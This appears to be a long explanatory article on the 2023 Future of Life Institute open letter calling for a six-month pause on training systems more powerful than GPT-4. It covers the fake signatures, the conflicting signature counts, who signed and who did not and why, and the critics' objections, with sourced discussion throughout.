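# Who Signed the 2023 "Pause Giant AI Experiments" Open Letter

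## What did the letter ask for, and how many people signed it?

"Pause Giant AI Experiments" is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit, released in the last week of March 2023. In it FLI asked all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the language model OpenAI had announced two weeks earlier. Tens of thousands of people signed, among them the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk, and people were soon routinely citing the list of names as evidence that experts were alarmed. Published totals range from 1,100 to more than 50,000 signatures, mostly because the people who published them were counting different things.

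The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was founded in 2014, and its president is Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, published on 31 March 2023, describes its work as steering transformative technologies towards benefiting life and away from extreme, large-scale risks. Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million in 2015, according to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess*. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* first called the Musk Foundation FLI's primary donor, which Reuters later corrected to a major donor. FLI's index page, *FLI Open Letters*, lists well over a dozen letters. An older one, against autonomous weapons, has 34,378 signatures, more than FLI's website now gives for the Pause letter.

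GPT-4 was very new when the letter came out. *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, a WIRED report from that week, said the model scored highly on academic tests and could solve questions most people had thought beyond AI systems, but still made trivial logical mistakes and sometimes invented facts. The public could use it through OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. Microsoft had put $10 billion into OpenAI and was using its technology in the Bing search engine. Google, which had until then held back its own language models, had rushed out a rival called Bard. The letter's first paragraph calls this competition an "out-of-control race".

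The central demand of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was that labs pause immediately. The pause was to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and if labs could not arrange it quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium." It did not cover AI research in general or systems already on the market. During the six months, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, overseen by outside auditors, to ensure that any system adhering to them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This is the standard of proof in a criminal trial, and it is a strange one to expect within half a year for systems that, as FLI said earlier in the letter, not even their creators could understand or predict.

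The letter had a second set of demands, which the press mostly overlooked but every signatory endorsed, at least on paper. FLI wanted developers and policymakers to speed up work on new regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks to distinguish synthetic material from real, auditing and certification, liability for harm, public funding for safety research, and institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption to come. It conceded in the FAQ that this work would take longer than six months.

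A late change to the letter removed its only concrete example of something the pause would have stopped. WIRED at first quoted a version in which the systems to be paused included "the currently-being-trained GPT-5". Hannah Wong, a spokesperson for OpenAI, told the magazine that the company was not training GPT-5, and the final text lacks the phrase. On the night of 29 March, WIRED added a note about an error in an earlier draft of the letter, presumably the reference to GPT-5.

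The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4", and people asked FLI what it meant. FLI answered in its FAQ that the measure was training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Most researchers, FLI wrote, agree that this total is currently a good proxy for how powerful a model is, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. The proxy is practical because a lab can estimate a run's compute in advance, whereas nobody can test the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. But FLI named no threshold, and GPT-4 was an awkward benchmark because OpenAI had not disclosed the details of how it built the model. FLI knew this, since Akhil (2023) remarked on the secrecy in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* the same day the FAQ appeared. An outside inspector therefore could not have known where the limit was, and the letter includes no proposal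 for verifying that a lab had stayed below it.

FLI's staff wrote the text after consulting Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several NGOs that work on AI. According to the FAQ, the other signatories had no part in the drafting and learned of the letter only when someone asked them to sign it. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a course paper for which two MIT students interviewed early signers, reports that FLI personally approached leading researchers and industry figures and had hundreds of their signatures weeks before publication. The list therefore began with people FLI had chosen, and others were added through a web form that anyone could fill in.

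### The false names

FLI had sent the letter out under embargo, but somebody shared it on social media too early, and strangers began adding names through the form before FLI was ready to publish widely. Entries seem to have gone onto the public list before anyone had checked them, with someone at FLI deleting fakes as they were noticed.

Brandon Gorrell of the online magazine Pirate Wires reports in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Bill Gates were both listed at the top of the signatories before the embargo lifted. Altman's name was the more damaging because he appeared to be calling on his own company to stop. When Gorrell emailed FLI, its vice-president, Anthony Aguirre, replied that both signatures were fake and that FLI had removed them and tightened its vetting as soon as it found out. After the embargo lifted and the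 letter spread on Twitter, Altman's name reappeared, and then the rapper Ja Rule's name appeared at the top. Vice reports that fake signatures from Xi Jinping, the president of China, and Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist at Meta, also appeared in the first days, but doesn't say exactly when. LeCun opposed the letter and publicly denied having signed it.

FLI then paused the display of new names. In a notice above the list, which by then had a little over 1,100 names, it said that the pause would let vetting catch up, that it was still collecting signatures, and that it had directly verified the names near the top. On 31 March, FLI wrote in its FAQ that the early leak had caused "verification challenges", that some people had "maliciously" added others, and that every name at the top of the list was now genuine.

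It is not quite clear which signatories that assurance covered. Vice reported, in a passage about the famous ones, that FLI had confirmed all signatories to be "independently verified through direct communication". FLI's own notice and FAQ cover only the top of the list. That narrower claim is more believable, since contacting every signer would have been a very large job for a staff of a few dozen. Reuters reporter Krystal Hu separately confirmed that Musk and Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, had signed, and Tegmark vouched for Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Several people who work in AI still told Gorrell that they didn't trust any of it.

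### Why the totals differ

Once FLI put up that notice, there were two counts. The collected signatures were all those submitted through the form, checked or not, and the displayed count was the total on FLI's page. On most petitions the two are close enough that nobody needs to distinguish them, but FLI had deliberately made them differ in the same week that reporters were reporting the number.

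The best evidence for this comes from a single day. On Friday 31 March Reuters gave the letter more than 1,800 signatures. On the same Friday Akhil told the newsletter's readers that over 30,000 people had signed. Neither has to be wrong. The Reuters number fits what a journalist could see on the page, where growth had been slow all week: over 1,100 on Tuesday night in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), over 1,100 again the next morning for Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, and more than 1,200 on Thursday, when Fortune (2023) mentioned that vetting was still going on. The newsletter number fits what FLI had in its database. The FAQ points the same way. In it FLI counted over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors among the signers, and those two groups together would outnumber everyone Reuters could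 see. (FLI treated the FAQ as a live document, so these figures may be somewhat later than its date.)

Later totals also vary. Struckman and Kupiec reported over 50,000 signatures in under two months, while WIRED reported nearly 35,000 in August 2023. The Future of Life Institute gave the figure as "more than 30,000" in both a press release, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), and an anniversary post, Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024).

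Since then the website has mostly shown 31,810 signatures. That figure appeared in June 2025 in the sidebar of a signatories page that the Future of Life Institute first published in 2016, and in a sidebar on the institute's site on 12 February 2026. A snapshot from 23 February 2026, however, shows 33,705, which fits the often-quoted "more than 33,000". A third-party database's copy of the letter's page from 26 March 2026 shows 31,810 again, and the page itself still showed that number in August.

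| Date | Figure | Where | What it probably counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 March 2023 | over 1,100 | Daily Nous | Names on the page |
| 29 March 2023 | over 1,100 | Kahn | Names on the page |
| 30 March 2023 | more than 1,200 | Fortune | Names on the page |
| 31 March 2023 | more than 1,800 | Reuters | Names on the page, during vetting |
| 31 March 2023 | over 30,000 | Akhil, for FLI | Collected signatures |
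| About the same time | more than 30,000 | Vice | Collected signatures, via FLI |
| About May 2023 | over 50,000 | Struckman and Kupiec | Collected signatures |
| August 2023 | nearly 35,000 | WIRED | Displayed count, rounded up |
| 21 September 2023 | more than 30,000 | Future of Life Institute | Unclear, perhaps vetted names |
| 22 March 2024 | more than 30,000 | Aguirre, for FLI | Unclear, perhaps vetted names |
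| June 2025 | 31,810 | Future of Life Institute, sidebar | Displayed count |
| 12 February 2026 | 31,810 | Future of Life Institute, sidebar | Displayed count |
| 23 February 2026 | 33,705 | Snapshot | Displayed count, from a second counter |
| 26 March 2026 | 31,810 | Future of Life Institute, copy of the letter's page | Displayed count |
| August 2026 | 31,810 | Future of Life Institute, the letter's page | Displayed count |

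The last column is inferred. FLI has said only that it was collecting names it did not yet show for a time in March 2023.

The figure of 50,000 is the outlier, and Struckman and Kupiec give no source for it. It could be a count of submissions: if 30,000 people had filled in the form within days, another 20,000 could plausibly have done so over the next seven weeks. If so, more than 18,000 submissions, over a third of the total, never appeared on the page. Some must have been spam, jokes or duplicates, but others may well have come from real people who never answered a confirmation email. The number of people who signed is therefore probably below 50,000 and somewhat above 31,810, but nobody outside FLI can say by how much without a breakdown of the rejections.

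The meaning of FLI's own phrase "over 30,000" has also changed. In March 2023 it almost certainly meant raw submissions. If the students were right, submissions had passed 50,000 well before September, so by then the phrase more likely referred to the names left after vetting. FLI also changed its description of the signatories, from "concerned individuals" in the newsletter to "experts, researchers, industry figures and other leaders" in the press release, although the form had been open to everyone.

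The signature count on the letter's page fell by 1,895 between the February and March 2026 copies, but FLI is unlikely to have removed that many names. The lower figure was already on FLI's website eleven days before the February snapshot, and also eight months before that. It seems much more likely that the site stored two totals for the letter and that the figure on the letter's page later changed to match the one in the sidebars. FLI has attached no explanation to either figure. A few names do come off the list; Ken Holstein, who teaches human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon, asked FLI to remove his a day after signing.

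The 31,810 figure may not be a running tally. The letter's page still invites visitors to sign, yet the total did not change between June 2025 and August 2026. The figure may be older still, since it also appears in a copy of FLI's index whose newest letter dates from February 2024. The count for FLI's Statement on Superintelligence, its 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support, was also unchanged, at 134,015 in February, March and August 2026. A petition that gathered that many signatures in a few months would not suddenly stop gaining them. Both totals look like stored values that FLI rarely or never updates, and 33,705 could be a more recent count than 31,810.

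### What the vetting can establish

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) now describes its checks in a note attached to its lists of signatories. It says every signature it publishes goes through email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by a member of its data vetting team. Some signatures go through a further step and are labeled "verified", which means that either FLI confirmed the signature directly with the person or the person stated at a public web address that they signed.

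The upper tier is good evidence that a prominent person signed, particularly where there is a public declaration, because then nobody has to rely on FLI's word. The evidence is weaker for ordinary signers. An email check shows only that whoever filled in the form can open a certain inbox. A university or company address is fairly good evidence of who that person is, but FLI does not mention requiring one, and a free account in someone else's name would presumably pass. A duplicate filter may miss one person with two accounts. The human reviewer will stop signatures in the names of Xi Jinping and Ja Rule, but has no obvious reason to stop a plausible name with a plausible job. The letter's page gives an address for people who believe they were listed in error, but this helps only those who think to check the list.

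The displayed total is still probably a fair rough count of the people who wanted to be on the list. Nearly all the fakes that came to light were celebrities, and people spotted them quickly. Pranksters have less reason to impersonate someone unknown. The job titles are much less reliable. Outside the "verified" tier, FLI describes no check on whether signers hold the positions they entered, and even direct contact, as FLI defines it, confirms only the signature. FLI's count of 1,800 chief executives in the spring of 2023 relied on what signers wrote about themselves. Most of them had probably not yet been vetted, and the title could include someone running a one-person company.

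## Who signed, who did not, and why?

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) gives early counts of over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors among the signatories. The institute (FLI) seems to have published no other figures on what kinds of people signed, and there is no known breakdown by job, country or gender. The best substitute is a copy of FLI's early list of signatories, which somebody posted to an online discussion group while FLI was not displaying new names. It has more than a thousand entries, each with whatever the signer typed about themselves. Several people appear twice, and one entry repeats word for word the description of a retired US senator who has his own entry. The list is also not a fair sample of everyone who signed later, since it starts with the people FLI had approached.

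Leading AI researchers signed the letter. Yoshua Bengio's name comes first and Stuart Russell's second. Bengio had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Other signatories include John Hopfield, who invented associative neural networks; Andrew Barto, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards; Joseph Sifakis, another Turing Award winner; Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University; Carles Sierra, the president of the European Association for AI; and Bart Selman, a co-founder of the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

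The number of professors is much weaker evidence for that. A great many of them were not professors of AI, and FLI didn't claim they all were. Among nine consecutive names on the early list, five were professors of chemistry, physics, materials science or chemical engineering, and two were computer scientists. Physicists are especially common, perhaps because Tegmark and Aguirre are physicists and FLI began by writing to people it knew.

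Musk and Wozniak are the best-known executives on the list. Two others ran AI companies: Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, which helped create the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Co-founders of Pinterest and Ripple signed, as did the chief executive of Getty Images and Jaan Tallinn, an investor who co-founded Skype and FLI. Several chief executives early in the list give their title but no company. Five of the first twenty signatories list FLI as an affiliation, as do at least five further down. People behind an open letter normally sign it, but their signatures are not independent endorsements.

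The historian Yuval Noah Harari, the Harvard political scientist Danielle Allen and the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu could all have signed without any view on machine learning, because the letter also covered politics and work. In it, FLI asked whether machines should flood people's information channels with propaganda and take over even fulfilling jobs, and called for institutions that could cope with the disruption from AI, especially to democracy. Other public figures who signed include Andrew Yang, who ran for US president in 2020, and Rachel Bronson, the head of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

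The lower part of the early list is much more like an ordinary petition. It has dozens of students and software engineers, two pilots, an electrician, a staff nurse, an esthetician and a Buddhist teacher. One woman described herself as "retired, mother, grandmother; what else is needed?" Many people gave only a name.

### The missing laboratories

Nobody on the early list appears to name OpenAI or Anthropic as an employer. An employee of either company could have left the employer field blank, but one who wanted the signature to influence readers probably would not have. A few signers had past ties to OpenAI. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, had advised it on policy, and Phillip Isola, who studies computer vision at MIT, had spent a year there as a visiting researcher.

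Employees of other large AI developers did sign. Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* mentioned engineers from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and the early list includes three research scientists there: Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar. Krakovna also co-founded FLI. About a dozen more people gave Microsoft, Google or Meta as their employer. Most of them were software engineers, and one managed customer accounts, so their signatures are weak evidence of what the teams building the largest models thought.

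None of the heads of the leading labs signed, and the entry for Altman was fake. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic did not sign, nor did Geoffrey Hinton, who with Bengio is one of the so-called godfathers of AI. An Anthropic spokesperson gave Kahn a noncommittal reply, saying it was helpful for people to begin debating different approaches to safety.

Two months later, Hinton and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a different text, The Conversation reported. It was a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), another American non-profit, published it on 30 May 2023. Bengio signed both texts, and the CAIS list also includes Isola, Selman and other researchers who had signed the Pause letter.

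A lab's chief executive who signed the Pause letter would have been calling on his own company to stop its most important project immediately, and would have had to explain why the work was continuing. The CAIS statement contains no demand, no deadline and no mention of any company. Altman had complained that the Pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", but, as Fortune (2023) pointed out, the 22-word CAIS statement hardly has room for more nuance. It seems more likely that he signed it because it required nothing of OpenAI.

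Signing the CAIS statement requires a stronger belief about AI's dangers, though, because nobody could honestly sign it without thinking that AI might kill everyone. The word "extinction" does not appear in the Pause letter. FLI raised propaganda, lost jobs, human obsolescence and loss of control in it as separate questions, and a person could sign because of any one of them. The chief executives were therefore more willing to sign a warning about human extinction than a call for a modest delay.

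Timing may also have mattered. By the end of May, people had been arguing about AI risk in public for two months, and admitting to fears about it had become less embarrassing. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reports that Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, called the statement a "coming out" for some industry leaders. Vice quotes CAIS's explanation that it meant the statement to create common knowledge of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously.

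But timing can't be the whole explanation, because the same thing happened again in July 2026. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. Fortune (2026) noted that they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

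### Why the early signers signed

Most of what is known about why less famous people signed comes from the course paper by Struckman and Kupiec. The two students emailed the first hundred signers whose addresses were public, and nearly all the early signers from MIT, whom they could be sure of reaching by email. Their 143 emails brought 37 contributions. They interviewed 21 signers, asking for half an hour each, and the others filled in one of two online forms. The interviewees came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives. At least one person they quote, the retired Microsoft vice-president Yu-Ting Kuo, had not signed.

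Struckman and Kupiec rightly warn of their "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". About three quarters of the people they wrote to didn't answer, MIT is heavily over-represented, and signers with mixed feelings may have been more eager than others to explain themselves. Everyone in the sample signed early, so it tells us almost nothing about later signers such as the nurse or the electrician. The interviewees also read and approved what the students wrote about them. The forms asked people to rate statements from 1 to 5, such as whether a moratorium was necessary and whether it would happen, but Struckman and Kupiec show the ratings only as charts and base their conclusions on what people told them.

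Almost none of these signers had much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed expected one. He told the students that he did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing, although the letter he signed asked them to do that. He wanted outsiders to be able to scrutinise the data and methods behind new models.

Others disagreed with the text more broadly. Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" but signed because he saw it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought that FLI had made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, but that the prominent names at the top could help the letter influence the public. One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter.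 Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, described more typical reasoning. He said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, so people weigh it up and sign if they share its general sentiment.

Hindsight may have affected what the signers said. The students did most of their interviews in late April and early May, when it was already obvious that no lab was going to pause. Some signers who said they had never expected a pause may have been more hopeful in March than they remembered. But hindsight can't explain Vardi's objections to the text or Perilli's opposition to stopping OpenAI, and within days of publication FLI acknowledged in its FAQ that some signers were hedging and that not all of them fully agreed with the letter.

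Some interviewees did want the pause the letter called for. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought a pause would be particularly wise. James Koppel, a software engineer whose main concern is existential risk, wanted one much longer than six months. He thought that nobody could safely develop systems more powerful than GPT-4, and that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to try.

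Koppel was in a minority. According to Struckman and Kupiec, a large majority of their interviewees did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario" in parts of the letter, a phrase that comes from an anonymous respondent. The students give no count, so this is their impression of the conversations, but it fits well with the worries people described to them. Most interviewees brought up lost jobs. Vardi expected phishing emails to become more numerous and more convincing. Isola was most worried about countries adapting the models for war. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, was angry about how technology companies treated the people in poorer countries who moderate their content, and he called releasing systems that nobody understands "just bad engineering".

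Every signer in the sample agreed that AI development was moving too fast and that the free market could not be trusted with AI on its own, but they differed widely on what to do. Barto wanted strong regulation of industry but not of research, while Vardi and Isola, with varying degrees of certainty, raised the idea of controlling advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons.

Of the signatories who did not expect a pause, some were trying to reach the developers themselves. Reiner thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, since a lab that slows down alone may lose to its rivals. Perilli found this naive because he thought someone with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to build artificial general intelligence would not let a group of ethicists get in the way. Winfield was aiming at regulators because he thought they could bring about change, while a thousand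 signatures would not. Nearly everyone hoped to reach the public. Joe Kwon, an MIT researcher who works on making models behave as expected, said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks even if the moratorium failed.

Tallinn described his motives similarly in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023). He wrote that he had supported the letter to make AI experts' growing fears known and "to see how people responded". Because Tallinn co-founded the organisation that asked for the pause, his account is better evidence than any of the interviews that the pause was partly a means of getting attention.

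### What signers did next

FLI collected statements from eight prominent signers for that September 2023 press release, which marked the end of the proposed six-month pause. None of them complained that the labs had failed to pause. Allen was relieved that governments were working faster. Wozniak wanted rules that would hold people responsible for the harm their systems cause. Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, was the most disappointed. He wrote that there had been "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action", listed laws that nobody had passed, and noted that no large company had disclosed its training data. FLI was using the release to argue for regulation, which probably influenced what it asked people to write about, but it is still odd that the signers said so little about the pause.

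Musk's later conduct is the hardest to reconcile with his signature. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and was its largest early donor, but he left its board in 2018 and had more recently criticised it for starting a for-profit arm and taking billions of dollars from Microsoft. According to Fortune (2023), he had launched a competitor, xAI, by 19 July 2023. The six-month pause he had asked for would have lasted until 22 September. Launching a company did not break the letter's terms, which concerned training systems more powerful than GPT-4. But he entered the race less than four months after calling on others to step back from it. That makes his signature poor evidence that he sincerely wanted everyone to stop, though the launch date alone does not show whether he was already planning xAI when he signed.

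Ian Hogarth, an investor and co-author of the annual State of AI Report, was more consistent. His name is in the lower half of the early list, among software engineers and research assistants. Later in 2023 he became chair of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, where he could act on the letter's call for governments to build up their own expertise and oversight.

Russell gave the letter much credit in his September 2023 statement. He had once imagined an email exchange in which an alien civilisation warns humanity that it is coming and gets an out-of-office reply. He wrote that after the Pause letter, humanity had come back to the office and finally read the email.

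Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems* quotes Bengio as saying that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier, but that the unexpected acceleration of AI had changed his mind. In 2025, according to BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call to ban superintelligence development*, he founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on guardrails for AI agents, and signed FLI's Statement on Superintelligence, which goes further than the Pause letter because it has no six-month limit. Hinton, who had not signed the Pause letter, also signed the 2025 statement.

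## What did critics object to, and how were they answered?

Within days of FLI's letter, Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) described an expected split between AI's critics and enthusiasts, and another among the critics themselves. Some critics thought the letter made AI sound far more powerful than it was, while others thought it badly understated the danger. Optimists disliked the letter too. In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, the machine-learning teacher Andrew Ng called the proposal ill-advised and complained that it had received more attention than it deserved.

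### Hype and present harms

The fullest case that FLI was exaggerating came from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed with FLI that misinformation, jobs and safety were among the main risks of AI, but argued that FLI had described a speculative version of each and ignored the version that was already hurting people. They argued that disinformation is easy to write but hard to spread, and that freely available models had been able to write it for some time without anyone prominently using them to do so. They worried more about people trusting a chatbot's mistakes. The news site CNET had drafted 77 financial articles with an automated tool and later found errors in 41 of them.

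On jobs, they thought GPT-4's exam results were poor evidence of its usefulness at work, while companies were already building image generators from artists' work without paying for it. They were less concerned about losing control of civilisation than about personal assistants that hackers could turn against their users, which would require no improvement in the models. They called the letter "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates the powers of its target. They argued that this helps AI companies by making their products sound otherworldly and giving them an excuse to keep the details secret.

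Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), were more concerned with who holds power. With Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, they had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of ever-larger language models. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, the four blamed AI's harms on the people and companies that deploy it, and wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them as agreeing with some of FLI's recommendations, such as watermarking, but saying that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Vice that the letter was "essentially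 misdirection".

The Future of Life Institute answered in its FAQ that present and future harms "are not mutually exclusive challenges". It listed discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers among the harms that concerned it, and mentioned its support for the EU's AI Act and for US action against misleading claims about AI. On hype, it said that no law of nature rules out AI that matches the best humans at almost any task, but acknowledged that it might be wrong about how soon such systems would arrive.

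FLI was right that nobody has to choose between the two concerns. But the critics' main point was that attention is limited, and a minister who spends a week on the end of civilisation can't spend that week on underpaid content moderators. This was a claim about how people reacted to the letter, which the critics had no good way to measure in the first few days. FLI's demands for audits and liability would have helped with harms the critics cared about, but the pause itself would not have, because, as Gebru pointed out, it left every existing model in use.

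The charge of exaggeration has held up less well. Narayanan and Kapoor had a point about exams, but there is now a better test of usefulness at work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 in a paper of that name. AI agents attempt real paid freelance projects, and evaluators count how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on only 2.5% of projects, so FLI was premature when it wrote in March 2023 that AI systems were "now becoming human-competitive at general tasks". But the claim had some basis, because agents were already matching professionals on a few projects, and later models have beaten that score.

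These results don't show that a pause would have worked, since FLI could be right about where AI was heading and still have proposed a poor remedy. The benefit of a six-month pause would have depended on whether the labs complied and what they learned about safety during it, and later progress isn't evidence about either. The pause might only have delayed the same systems by six months.

The critics have not changed their minds. Berkman Klein Center's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises Narayanan and Kapoor's later view that AI is comparable to electricity and will have a large impact, but is nothing like a separate species. That view is compatible with very capable models. According to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender still argues that companies' alarming claims distract from environmental destruction and exploited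 workers.

### The cited research

FLI claimed that AI with human-competitive intelligence could pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research," and listed sources. Reuters counted 12 cited works and reported that four experts objected to how FLI had used theirs. Three of them, Bender, Gebru and Mitchell, co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, the first work on the list. Bender said the paper's risks were about people concentrating power, reproducing oppression, damaging the information ecosystem and wasting energy, and had never been about AI being too powerful. The fourth, Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, had argued that present-day AI could already influence decisions about climate change and nuclear war. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters.

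Tegmark replied that citing people doesn't mean that they endorse the letter, or that FLI endorses everything they think. That is true, and it would have been a good answer if the critics had complained only that FLI made them look like supporters. But he also said, "If we cite someone, it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence," and the critics were right to object to the citation, because Bender disputed that sentence. It is about systems with human-competitive intelligence, and her paper was about language models, which she doesn't think have such intelligence. FLI could have argued that GPT-4 was already human-competitive, which would have made research on language models relevant, but that was the point in dispute.

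The dispute was fairly small, though. The four objectors wrote only two of the twelve works FLI cited, and another cited author, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, stood by the letter. He told Reuters that it was sensible to consider black swan events, which seem unlikely but would be devastating.

### Vagueness and enforcement

Mitchell told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. At an MIT event on 13 April 2023, Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail. According to Business Insider, he also said he really agreed with parts of its thrust. FLI's answer was to measure power by training compute.

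Altman made a more damaging remark at the same event, saying that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would "make them better in other ways" (Musto, 2023, *OpenAI CEO says era of giant AI models is over*). If he was right, a lab could stay under a compute threshold and still build something more capable than GPT-4, and the threshold would even give it a reason to try. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argued that new abilities and risks would come mainly from the thousands of apps and plugins that connect models to the world. They also noted that a model in the same class as GPT-3 could already run on a 2020 MacBook Air, so nobody could contain it. That is a good reason not to try to recall small models, but FLI had not proposed this.

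Bill Gates doubted that a pause could work. "I don't think asking one particular group to pause solves the challenges," he told Reuters (quoted in Fortune, 2023). He thought enforcement would have large gaps and companies all over the world would need to take part. Gates co-founded Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, so he was hardly neutral, but someone with no stake in the company could have raised the same objection.

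The Future of Life Institute (FLI) replied at greater length in a policy brief, *Policymaking in the Pause*, published on 12 April 2023. One of its seven recommendations explains how a government could enforce a limit on compute. Training a model like GPT-4 takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and only a few companies supply them, so governments can monitor chips more easily than data, talent or algorithms. FLI wanted governments to track how data centres use their compute, make suppliers check who their customers are, and give developers access to large amounts of compute only after a thorough risk assessment. It also wanted firmware on the chips to alert regulators to unauthorised training runs.

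This is a serious answer to Gates, but nobody could have used it in the spring of 2023. FLI admitted in the brief that governments might not carry out all of its recommendations within six months. Governments would have needed the pause itself to set up the means of enforcing it, so a pause that spring would have depended on the labs' goodwill. FLI still named no threshold, and left that to new national agencies.

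FLI also conceded that better chips and algorithms would reduce the resources needed for training. In a September interview, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), Tegmark compared small, efficient models to nuclear weapons that fit in a suitcase. He still thought large clusters of chips were the easiest hardware to regulate, but a fixed limit on compute would have become less useful every year.

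### Who would gain from a pause

Some critics suspected that FLI's letter was aimed at OpenAI. Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, argued that a limit at GPT-4's level would stop OpenAI from advancing while others caught up, including companies that employed some of the signers. Musk's connection to FLI added to this suspicion. His foundation gave FLI about €3.5 million in 2021, making it the largest listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Tegmark told Reuters that the idea of Musk trying to slow down a competitor was "quite hilarious" and that Musk had no part in drafting the letter.

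The suspicion about motive is hard to prove, but the limit would have restricted OpenAI more than its rivals whatever anyone intended. FLI's April brief cited an outside estimate that OpenAI had used about 700% more compute for GPT-4, or eight times as much, than any developer had used for the next largest model. A rival could therefore have increased its largest training run almost eightfold before reaching a threshold set at GPT-4's level. OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time, so based on what was public in April 2023, the pause might not have interrupted any training run.

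FLI replied in the FAQ that six months was too short for others to catch up, and that nobody "wins" by developing a system they may be unable to control. The first answer is reasonable for a six-month pause, and it applies to China too. But FLI had asked for *at least* six months, and wanted labs to develop protocols that would make new systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. A pause that lasted until labs had done so could easily have been long enough for rivals to catch up.

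Some critics in Washington thought even a temporary pause could help China. R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause* warned that a unilateral halt might erode democracies' advantages over China. ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) made a similar argument against later calls for a ban, saying that nations that restrict inquiry fall behind. Tegmark told Albergotti that the problem was "overhyped" and that lobbyists used it to derail regulation. He said the Chinese government had cracked down on its technology companies harder than the American government had, and would be terrified of one of them building a superintelligence that could overthrow it. He may well be right about its motives, but a government that wants to control its companies may still want them to keep up with American ones.

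The more technical arguments came up in the *AI Pause Debate*, a series of posts that began in September 2023 on the EA Forum, a website for effective altruists. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Nora Belrose of the research group EleutherAI argued that safety researchers learn by testing their ideas on powerful models. She warned that during a pause they would have nothing stronger than GPT-4 to work with, and might go back to the kind of theorising that she thought had achieved little before large language models existed.

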